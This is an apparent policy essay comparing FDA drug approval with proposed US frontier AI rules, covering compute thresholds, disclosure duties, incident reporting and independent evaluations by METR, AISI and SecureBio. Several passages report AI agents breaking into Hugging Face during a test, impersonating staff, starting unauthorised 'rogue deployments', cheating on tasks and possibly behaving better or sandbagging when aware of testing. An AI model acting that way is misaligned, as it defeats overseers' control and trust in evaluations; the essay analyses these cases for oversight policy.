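Hearings take time, so the law lets the government suspend a drug's approval at once if the drug poses an "imminent hazard to the public health", and hold an expedited hearing afterwards. Only the Secretary of Health and Human Services, a member of the president's cabinet, can do this, and the secretary cannot delegate the power, even to the head of the FDA. A similar rule for AI would make one senior politician answerable for an emergency suspension. It would also give that politician a way to punish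 a company, which is the danger Amodei wants the law to guard against.

The FDA often avoids a formal hearing. Under the federal regulation *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* (eCFR), it can tell a company that a problem looks serious enough to end sales and ask the company to waive its right to a hearing. If the company agrees, the agency publishes a short summary of both sides' views and withdraws the approval.

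The FDA can order recalls of medical devices, food, infant formula, tobacco and biological products such as vaccines. For ordinary drugs, it can only request a recall, backed by the threat of legal action. In 2018 Congress made an exception, letting the agency order recalls of controlled substances, such as opioids, that could cause death or serious harm. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Representative Dexter introduced in March, would extend this power to all drugs. Akin Gump's *Congress Takes Action on FDA Bills Ahead of August Recess* (2026) does not include the bill in its survey of advancing FDA legislation.

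### What the FDA needs a court for

The FDA cannot seize a company's goods or order it to stop breaking the law. It has to go through the Justice Department, which decides whether to bring a case and what to argue. *Litigating Authority for the FDA* (2022), an article based partly on interviews with former officials of both agencies, calls the FDA a "captive client" and suggests that Congress might let it use its own lawyers.

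To seize a drug, a federal prosecutor files a complaint and obtains a warrant, and a US marshal takes the goods. The government does not have to warn the manufacturer or, the Supreme Court has held, give it a hearing first. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* reports that companies leave more than 90% of seizures uncontested. To get an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, the government generally has to show that the company has broken the law and is likely to do so again. Most injunction cases end in a settlement that the court approves.

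| Action | Who decides | Court needed first? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing approval | FDA | No |
| Withdrawing approval | FDA, after offering a hearing | No |
| Emergency suspension of approval | Secretary of Health and Human Services | No |
| Ordering a recall | FDA, but not for most drugs | No |
| Fines for certain violations | FDA | No |
| Seizure of goods | Justice Department and a court | Yes |
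| Injunction | Justice Department and a court | Yes |

The FDA can rely on courts for seizures because it controls approval itself, so this division of power does not support court enforcement in AI. If a company sells a drug without approval, the government can prove the violation without asking a judge to assess the drug's risks. Without licensing for AI, a company could lawfully release a model, and a regulator that wanted to stop it might have to persuade a judge that the model was dangerous, which is much harder to prove, particularly in a hurry.

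### Where approval regulation fits AI badly

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI yet meets the conditions that make drug approval work. Their first reason is that AI models are much less uniform than drugs. Every pill of an approved drug contains the same molecule, so a side effect in one patient is evidence about all the others, and the regulator can combine thousands of cases. Customers can train an AI model further or build software around it, so the regulator would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one and whether evidence about the original still applies.

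When approval should apply is also less clear for AI models than for drugs. A drug that fails in trials is unlikely to hurt anyone afterwards, but a model that its developer never releases can still be dangerous if someone steals its weights. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for a large training run, as *Certified Safe* proposed, or even to operate a large data centre.

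Their second objection concerns uncertainty, and they distinguish two kinds. In the milder kind, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, people can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. In the deeper kind, they cannot list all the outcomes. Drug regulators have decades of data, so they face little of either. Testers of AI models look for the dangers they have thought of and may miss others. Banking regulators had the same trouble before 2008, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in use. Since 2024 this objection has weakened for cyber risks, which testers can now partly measure, but not for loss of control.

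The third difficulty is that AI risks can spread. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and a national regulator can protect its own citizens by keeping it out. A dangerous model in a country with lax rules could harm people anywhere, so countries would need to coordinate their rules much more closely than they do for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that a regulator could see enough of what developers do. For comparison, US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. However, training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it may be able to detect an undeclared project.

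They leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. Drug regulators had no power to veto drugs at first, and drug regulation developed together with pharmacology and statistics. They think AI rules could follow a similar path. Requirements to register models and report incidents would give regulators experience and data, better tests would show which risks are measurable, and approval might come later. International competition would not necessarily lower standards. European drug rules were once laxer than American ones, but Europe moved towards the American approach, and many observers now consider its rules stricter.

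The weakness of this gradual approach, as they acknowledge, is that the worst AI risks might not leave time to learn. Crises helped bring about the drug laws of 1938 and 1962. Improving rules after a crisis is tolerable when each mistake does limited harm, but very bad when the risk is biological weapons. This is a reason to give a regulator the power to block models even before the tests are as good as drug trials, provided that the power is narrow.

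### Amodei's case for faster drug approval

Amodei's complaint about slow drug approval is about the second error, delaying good products. He expects AI to produce so many drug candidates that the present system will "simply jam". He wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI predictions of toxicity in place of tests on several animal species, or simulated control groups in place of some trial participants. He also favours wider use of surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and brain diseases, and more radical forms of accelerated approval.

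Critics could call this inconsistent, because the head of an AI company is asking for stricter rules for AI, whose worst harms are still forecasts, and looser rules for drugs, which have killed people. Looser drug rules would also create demand for AI tools.

Amodei gives two reasons for treating AI and drugs differently. First, AI brings new dangers that emerge quickly and that nobody has experience of handling, whereas drug regulators already apply heavy scrutiny because they assume most candidates will fail. Second, he thinks AI will make drugs more effective and predictable, which will make that assumption too pessimistic. He adds that he does not want "a crop of snake-oil drugs".

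The first reason largely answers the charge, since regulation can be too lax in a field with no binding rules and too strict in one with 60 years of them. The second is a prediction that the FDA can check. If AI-designed drugs are better, more of them will pass phase 3, and the agency can then relax its requirements on that evidence. Amodei asks for little more than this on simulations, where he wants agencies to set the standards now and adopt the methods once they work. Surrogate endpoints, which he also supports, are riskier because they leave part of the proof until after approval, and companies have often failed to finish the studies they promised to do then.

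## Which developers and models the rules would cover, and what they must publish

The Advanced AI Framework would apply to only a few AI developers, whereas US drug law applies to every company that wants to sell a new drug, however small. To count as a covered developer, a company must develop models that take more than 10^25 operations to train. It must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

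### The compute test

An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb: six operations for every parameter and every token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. About two of the six operations go into making a prediction and four into working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the sum includes only these active ones. For a model with 250 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text, the sum is:

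6 × 250 billion × 10 trillion = 1.5 × 10^25 operations

This model is above the framework's threshold but far below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53. To reach the higher threshold, the developer would need almost seven times as much training text or a model almost seven times as large.

Legislators use training compute because it is a reasonable proxy for a model's ability and developers can calculate it before training begins. The research group Epoch AI points to the link between compute and benchmark scores, and notes that the European Union also uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks".

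In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models, from 12 developers, that were trained with more than 10^25 operations. One was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, which took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. Of the models with a numerical estimate, only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 exceeded 10^26. But Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, so any fixed threshold covers more models each year.

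Outsiders cannot tell precisely which models exceed the threshold, because many developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI had to estimate it for several models from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and could not rule out that another 22 models were also above 10^25 FLOP. A regulator would need the developers' own records to apply the threshold reliably.

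In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The draft keeps the 10^25 line and, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), counts later fine-tuning and other material modifications towards it. Like SB 53, it has two tiers. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the line is a "frontier developer", and a $500 million revenue test sets the second tier, for larger companies.

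### What the tests miss

Anthropic concedes that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time. Part of a model's ability also now comes from computing for longer when it answers a question, which a count of training operations leaves out. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o4-mini, were probably trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

Distillation makes the problem worse. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one and get much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Training a student model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens of such text takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the framework's threshold. Anthropic treats distillation as a security problem and wants developers to report unauthorised attempts to the agency and to each other. These reports may help the original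 developer, but they do not bring the copy under the rules.

The size test leaves out small firms with strong models. A company could train the 250-billion-parameter model above, earn $400 million, spend $900 million on research and have no obligations to the agency. California's legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might need further legislation.

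Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, mainly pose an enforcement problem. An agency can make a company restrict a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies from thousands of other people's computers. Rules are also hard to enforce against foreign developers. Five of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list are based outside the United States: ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China, Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. The October draft applies to anyone operating in US interstate or foreign commerce, but an American fine would do little to deter a foreign company with no American business.

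American companies sometimes modify foreign open models. In ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that Thinking Machines and Cursor had each taken the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data. If the original model was already above the compute threshold, it is unclear who should be responsible for the new version. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the required amount of compute, so it probably doesn't cover a company that adds a little training to someone else's model. The October draft, as Rijo describes it, covers anyone who has "trained" such a model, and a court could decide either way whether that includes further training. Epoch AI mentions a better test from discussions of the EU's AI Act, under which a modified model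 would count separately only if the changes significantly altered its risk.

### Capability thresholds

Anthropic suggests that legislators might eventually add a threshold based on what a model can do. This could cover a cheap, distilled or modified model that was good at, say, breaking into computer networks. However, a developer finds out what its model can do only by testing it, so the law would still need another rule to decide who has to test.

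California's SB 53 includes criteria for a good threshold. When the state's Department of Technology recommends its annual updates to the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the threshold is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold is simple and lets developers know in advance whether they are covered, which is hard to know under a capability threshold. A regulator could combine the two by using compute to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide which further duties apply. Models below the compute threshold would still need at least a short screening test, because otherwise capable models trained with little compute would escape the further duties.

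The Carnegie Endowment (2025) prefers to base coverage on the company instead of the model, and suggests that the rules could apply above a certain level of annual spending on AI research or compute. This approach handles distillation well, because a large company would remain covered whichever of its models turned out to be dangerous, but it would leave out small firms.

The framework's spending test may already matter more than its compute test. Anthropic has indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that the training took 3.4 × 10^25 operations. Any company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can afford such a training run. The compute test therefore mainly excludes big companies that spend their AI budgets on something other than large models.

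### What covered developers must publish and report

Anthropic's framework would give covered developers six main duties.

| Duty | Content | Timing | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | How the company evaluates each of the four listed risks, its safeguards, and the officer accountable | Always in force, with yearly certification of compliance | Public |
| System card | One model's tests, results, abilities and limits | At general release, if the model is materially more capable or less protected than earlier ones | Public |
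| Risk report | The risk that remains across the company's models after safeguards | Every six months | Public, with redactions |
| Incident report | Stolen weights, catastrophic harm, injury through loss of control, or dangerous deception of the developer by a model | Within 15 days of discovery | Government |
| Security programme | Protection of weights and equipment against outsiders and insiders, with regular test attacks | Continuous | Public in outline, agency in detail |
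| Whistleblower channels | An anonymous internal route for employees and contractors, and protection from retaliation | Continuous | Company, with a right to go to the agency |

The risk report is the most important of these. Anthropic wants it to be representative enough of what the developer knows that someone who reads only the public version would judge the level of risk much as someone with all the information would. Boeing had no comparable duty to disclose that its pilot took ten seconds to respond to MCAS in the simulator. Developers could redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but an independent evaluator would read the full version.

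These documents would matter even more if Congress chose Anthropic's option of forbidding the agency to act on its own view of a model's risk. If a company then left out an unfavorable test result, the agency might have no case.

The penalties therefore have to be large enough to make honesty worthwhile. Anthropic would forbid intentionally false or materially misleading statements and scale fines with a company's global revenue. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World, so the maximum fine for one violation would equal less than half an hour of that spending.

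### Models used only inside the company

A rule that applies at public release does not cover a model that the developer uses only for its own work. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company can run a new model internally without publishing a transparency report. Yet automated AI research, one of the four listed risks, takes place mostly inside AI companies. Agents can also escape control during a test.

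In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation group METR described the incident in an investigation published that August. A licence for public release would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during testing. Requiring approval before training or internal use might have, if the approval had come with rules for isolating agents during tests.

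SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Anthropic's six-monthly risk reports would include internal models that are "substantially riskier" than those the company offers to customers. But the developer would judge which models meet that description, and one could be in use for almost six months before it appeared in a report. Requiring developers to notify the agency before extensive internal use begins would close most of this gap.

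Incident reports are faster but depend heavily on definitions. The Hugging Face break-in fits Anthropic's definition of a critical safety incident poorly. A break-in that injures nobody, causes no catastrophe and involves no theft of or tampering with the developer's weights qualifies only if the model deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute every part of that. Hashim, who is very critical of the October draft overall, credits it with provisions on containment failure, which would presumably suit such a case better.

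LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems that OpenAI did not report, and suggests that this may be partly because the scope of the EU's existing reporting duty is unclear. The company running the agents also may not be the model's developer. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three events in October 2026 in which agents probed its website and impersonated staff during an evaluation by another firm, Trajectory Labs. The reporting duty Anthropic proposes would fall on the developer, which might learn of such an event late or never.

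Fifteen days is also too long to wait for an incident report when agents may still be attacking someone. SB 53 shortens the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Anthropic's framework has no emergency deadline.

### Do the rules protect incumbents?

Compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could absorb the cost of pre-release checks much more easily than start-ups could, and that licensing would leave fewer competitors. He was criticizing an FDA-style approval scheme, but reports and evaluations also cost money.

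Sacks made a similar complaint about the October draft in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), writing that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In late November he added that leading models now take roughly 10^27 operations, 100 times the draft's threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

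Anthropic usually answers the charge that it wants to burden rivals by saying that thresholds spare small firms. When it endorsed SB 53, it praised the exemptions for start-ups, which it considered less likely to develop powerful models. Its own proposals also count against the charge. In July 2025 it suggested a revenue threshold of about $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. The 2026 figure is five times as high and exempts more of its competitors.

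Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. Under the June framework this hardly matters to start-ups, because the size test exempts them. His objection is stronger against the October draft, whose lower tier has no size test and could cover a start-up that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run. The burden would depend on the duties. Developers in SB 53's lower tier mainly have to publish basic facts about each model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should not cost much. Congress could also add a revenue test to the lower tier. Another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, has one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

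The reply works less well for medium-sized challengers. Suppose that compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 2% of the budget for a company that spends $1 billion on research, but about 0.1% for Anthropic at its early-2026 rate of spending. A challenger may also reach the $1 billion spending threshold years before it makes a profit. An extra 2% is unlikely to decide whether such a company survives. A long delay to a release could, but the framework does not require companies to wait for approval.

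Raising the thresholds would help challengers but exempt more companies whose models might be dangerous. Congress could instead leave the thresholds unchanged and reduce the cost of complying, for example by paying for the evaluations of companies just above them.

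## What an independent evaluation examines and what it can miss

Under Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, every covered developer would have six months from the law's enactment to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would start from the developer's system cards and unredacted risk report, and would get access to its most capable models to run its own tests. It could also ask the developer about the models, the safeguards and the likelihood of a catastrophe. The framework would entitle it to "reasonable responses", which leaves the developer some room to refuse.

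The evaluator's published review would have to state whether the risk report contained enough information, whether its reasoning was sound, whether the redactions hid anything important, and whether the evaluator disagreed about the level of any of the four listed risks. The evaluator would have to protect trade secrets and national security but could otherwise generally publish its criticisms, including criticisms of the developer's conduct during the review.

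### One review from start to finish

METR did something close to this in spring 2026. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

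METR began its review on 6 March with a confidential supplement to the report and a shared chat channel for questioning Anthropic's staff. It already had answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. METR published the result on 8 May, nine weeks after it started. The review covered only one of the four listed risks.

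The survey was poor evidence. Its key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Five employees at first chose a less reassuring answer, and Anthropic followed up with each of them. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct that statement.

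METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. An evaluator judging a model before release would not have evidence from public use. METR wrote that it probably could not have fully agreed with Anthropic without outside evidence.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, although it let METR publish without redactions. The framework would not give developers a veto. Other reviews have been much lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. That same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access". A company could describe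 either arrangement as independent evaluation, so the law should require evaluators to publish what they saw and what they asked for but did not get.

### Capability and the risk left after safeguards

Evaluators find out what a model can do by testing a version with its safeguards switched off. To judge the remaining risk, they also have to test the safeguards and consider who might try to get round them and what else that person would need to cause harm. A very capable model with strong safeguards can pose less risk than a weaker model with none.

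The clearest recent example is in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity group's tests of several versions of OpenAI's flagship model, some with safeguards and some without. SecureBio received access on 26 October, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. The model scored about 61% on the questions it answered in a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with 21.6% for human experts. A version with no biological safeguards scored 69.8% on a test of evading the checks DNA-synthesis companies run on orders.

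The versions meant for the public refused every request on the second test, but much of that protection came from classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. With the classifiers off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas previous OpenAI models had refused all of them. Anyone who got past the classifiers would therefore rarely have met a refusal. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without classifiers.

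Safeguards also fail sometimes. In November, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimated a 6.2% chance that a single attempt would break the biological safeguards of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 47% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance could be higher, because attackers learn from their failures, or lower, because the company may notice them and close their accounts.

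Someone who breaks a model's safeguards is still far from having a weapon. Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to make one, so they use harmless substitutes. In one test from OpenAI's system card, quoted by Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, the model had to modify three benign organisms in a simulated laboratory. A 2025 trial with novices in a real laboratory found that AI models did not help them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave better advice on the same problems, so the trial is weak evidence about current models. Only a new trial could show whether better advice is enough to help novices.

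### Cyber operations, loss of control and automated research

To test models' ability to carry out cyber operations, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks, called ranges, and lets models attack them. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range that imitated a small, weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

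According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, in a median time of 15.4 hours and at a median cost of $168. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the runs tested the model's capability rather than what the public could do with the product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the simulation had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

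The US counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In July the two bodies jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. One test, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives a model a software flaw and measures whether it can write a working attack. This covers only part of an intruder's work, since the model does not have to find the flaw or move through a network.

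The risk of losing control of a model depends on how the model behaves and whether the company would catch it misbehaving. Gray Swan measures a mild form of misbehavior by counting how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. To study whether companies would catch misbehavior, METR ran a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March, with access to their best internal models. METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning that they keep running without the company's permission.

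According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), agents at all four companies could start a minimal deployment of this kind, but they were so bad at some of the necessary steps that they could not yet do meaningful damage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. A result like this goes out of date quickly, and because it is an expert judgment rather than a score, another team could not easily reproduce it.

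The largest evaluation of automated research took place at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held some 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staffing. They estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

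METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The estimate measures the speed of research, so a regulator would still have to decide how much speed is dangerous.

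### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts. Each attempt has a 0.999 chance of looking clean, so the chance that 500 independent attempts all look clean is:

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

If a model shows a behaviour in 1 of every 1,000 attempts on average, an evaluator who made 500 attempts would miss it 61% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 3,000 attempts, since 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05.

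| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance that 500 attempts miss it | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 attempts | 0.7% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | About 30,000 |

Asking a model three thousand short questions costs little, but three thousand runs on a range like Zero Energy would cost about $500,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and time per run, and would take more than five years if AISI ran them one after another. Users make far more attempts than any evaluator. If a model handled ten million tasks a day, a behaviour that occurred once in 10,000 tasks would occur 1,000 times a day.

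The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes the attempts are independent. Five hundred rewordings of one request give much less information than 500 different situations. If the behaviour occurs only in a situation the evaluator never sets up, no number of attempts will reveal it.

Evaluators can be fairly sure that a model has an ability after a dozen successful runs, but may need thousands of runs to be fairly sure that it lacks a rare bad behavior. For example, if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

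Evaluators also have little time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days. SecureBio had 18 days from first access to final report, and OpenAI changed the versions SecureBio was testing during that period. A failed attempt may also reflect the evaluator's skill more than the model's. Getting a model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation, requires suitable instructions, tools and time. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report on AI cyberattacks by the consultancy Booz Allen, concludes that testing models on their own "materially understates the risk", because attackers will combine them with other software. An evaluator that finds no dangerous ability should therefore describe how hard it tried to elicit one.

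A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is more troubling. It might then behave better than usual, or deliberately perform worse to seem less capable. Giving it more attempts does not help, because it could produce the same misleading result every time. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It disagreed mainly because it thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

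Even a sound result can go out of date, because a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 biology questions, some hazardous and some harmless, that the group now regularly puts to the same models. Most scores stayed flat in October and early November, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%. That change helped biologists, but a change towards answering hazardous questions could happen with as little notice, and the framework requires a new system card only at general release.

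### What deep access has turned up

Evaluators with deep access have found weak safeguards that the developer then fixed, misbehaviour that the developer's own tests had missed, and gaps in how companies monitor their own agents. They have also found public statements that were more reassuring than the private evidence. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of its report put the central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

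The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded after the later assessment that Anthropic had crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

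Outsiders cannot check most of this, so readers currently have to trust METR on automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since speeding up rivals would worsen the risk under review, but here the framework's protection of trade secrets conflicts with its aim of letting the public judge the risk.

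Deep access also helps only with the risks that evaluators examine. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers for chemical and biological risks. METR's review of the February report had not covered those risks, partly because METR lacks the expertise. No single evaluator is likely to be competent in all four.

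### Is the science too young for binding decisions?

Anthropic calls frontier AI evaluation a "young" discipline. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer. METR's estimate for automated research ranges from a small acceleration to almost a tripling. A regulator that acted on such results would sometimes block a safe model and sometimes officially clear a dangerous one, which might be worse than having no result.

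*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this as an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. It proposes using the law to produce evidence, as Amodei had argued disclosure rules could, but with public bodies checking what companies disclose. It treats California's SB 53 as a first step.

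Voluntary arrangements have produced evidence too. Within months, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reviews for a narrower right to redact, though no law required it to. But a company can withdraw voluntary access when the findings become inconvenient, and an evaluator with deep access to only one company has little to compare it with. When METR included other developers' models in its analysis of AI research, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR could not tell whether Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. Legally requiring all covered developers to give similar access would help settle such questions.

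Evaluation science is young, but that is a poor argument against compulsory evaluation. It is a stronger reason not to treat a clean evaluation as proof of safety, which a regulator would be tempted to do under a licensing system. Evaluators can already show convincingly that a model can break into a network or that a safeguard fails, and a regulator could reasonably act on such findings now. Evidence about loss of control and automated research still depends heavily on the judgment of a few experts, so binding decisions based on it would be much easier to dispute.

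A legal duty to test models will improve the science of testing only if other experts can check the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes a June 2026 executive order on these grounds, because it lets the director of the National Security Agency both set a classified standard for cyber capability and decide which models meet it. There are good reasons to keep the details of such tests secret, but a second group of testers with security clearances could still look for mistakes.

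## Who does the testing and who pays for it

METR could study Anthropic's models closely because Anthropic had agreed to give it access. A law that makes evaluation compulsory has to settle who chooses the evaluator and who pays. The main proposals in 2026 assigned testing to government staff, to private evaluators licensed by the government, or to an industry-funded body under federal supervision.

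### When the developer chooses its own evaluator

The Advanced AI Framework would start with private evaluators. They could not have a financial interest in the developer, and their reviewers would have to be free of major conflicts of interest. Anthropic suggests paying for the work with public money or a pooled fund but doesn't insist on either, so at first the developer would probably choose and pay the evaluator.

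Anthropic's October draft explicitly allows a developer to pay its evaluator as long as the payment does not depend on the result, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). That rule prevents outright bribery, but an evaluator also wants the developer to hire it again. Suppose an annual review earns $2 million, and a satisfied developer keeps the same evaluator for five years. A harsh first review then puts $8 million of later fees at risk, even though the first contract pays the same either way.

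Anthropic calls the resulting danger "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the evaluator who will ask the least of them and judge them most generously. An evaluator can be lenient without lying, in ways outsiders would struggle to notice. It can accept a vague answer about a safeguard, or stop testing after 500 attempts when 3,000 would have been better.

Credit ratings are the closest precedent for companies funding their own evaluators, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. A company that issues a bond pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay, and investors rely on the rating. This arrangement undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis, when many mortgage securities with top ratings collapsed. The fees may not have caused the bad ratings, since the agencies also misjudged house prices, as did many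 investors who had no conflict of interest. Defaults exposed the agencies' mistakes within a few years, but a lenient evaluation of an AI model's biological risks might go unnoticed until someone used the model in an attack.

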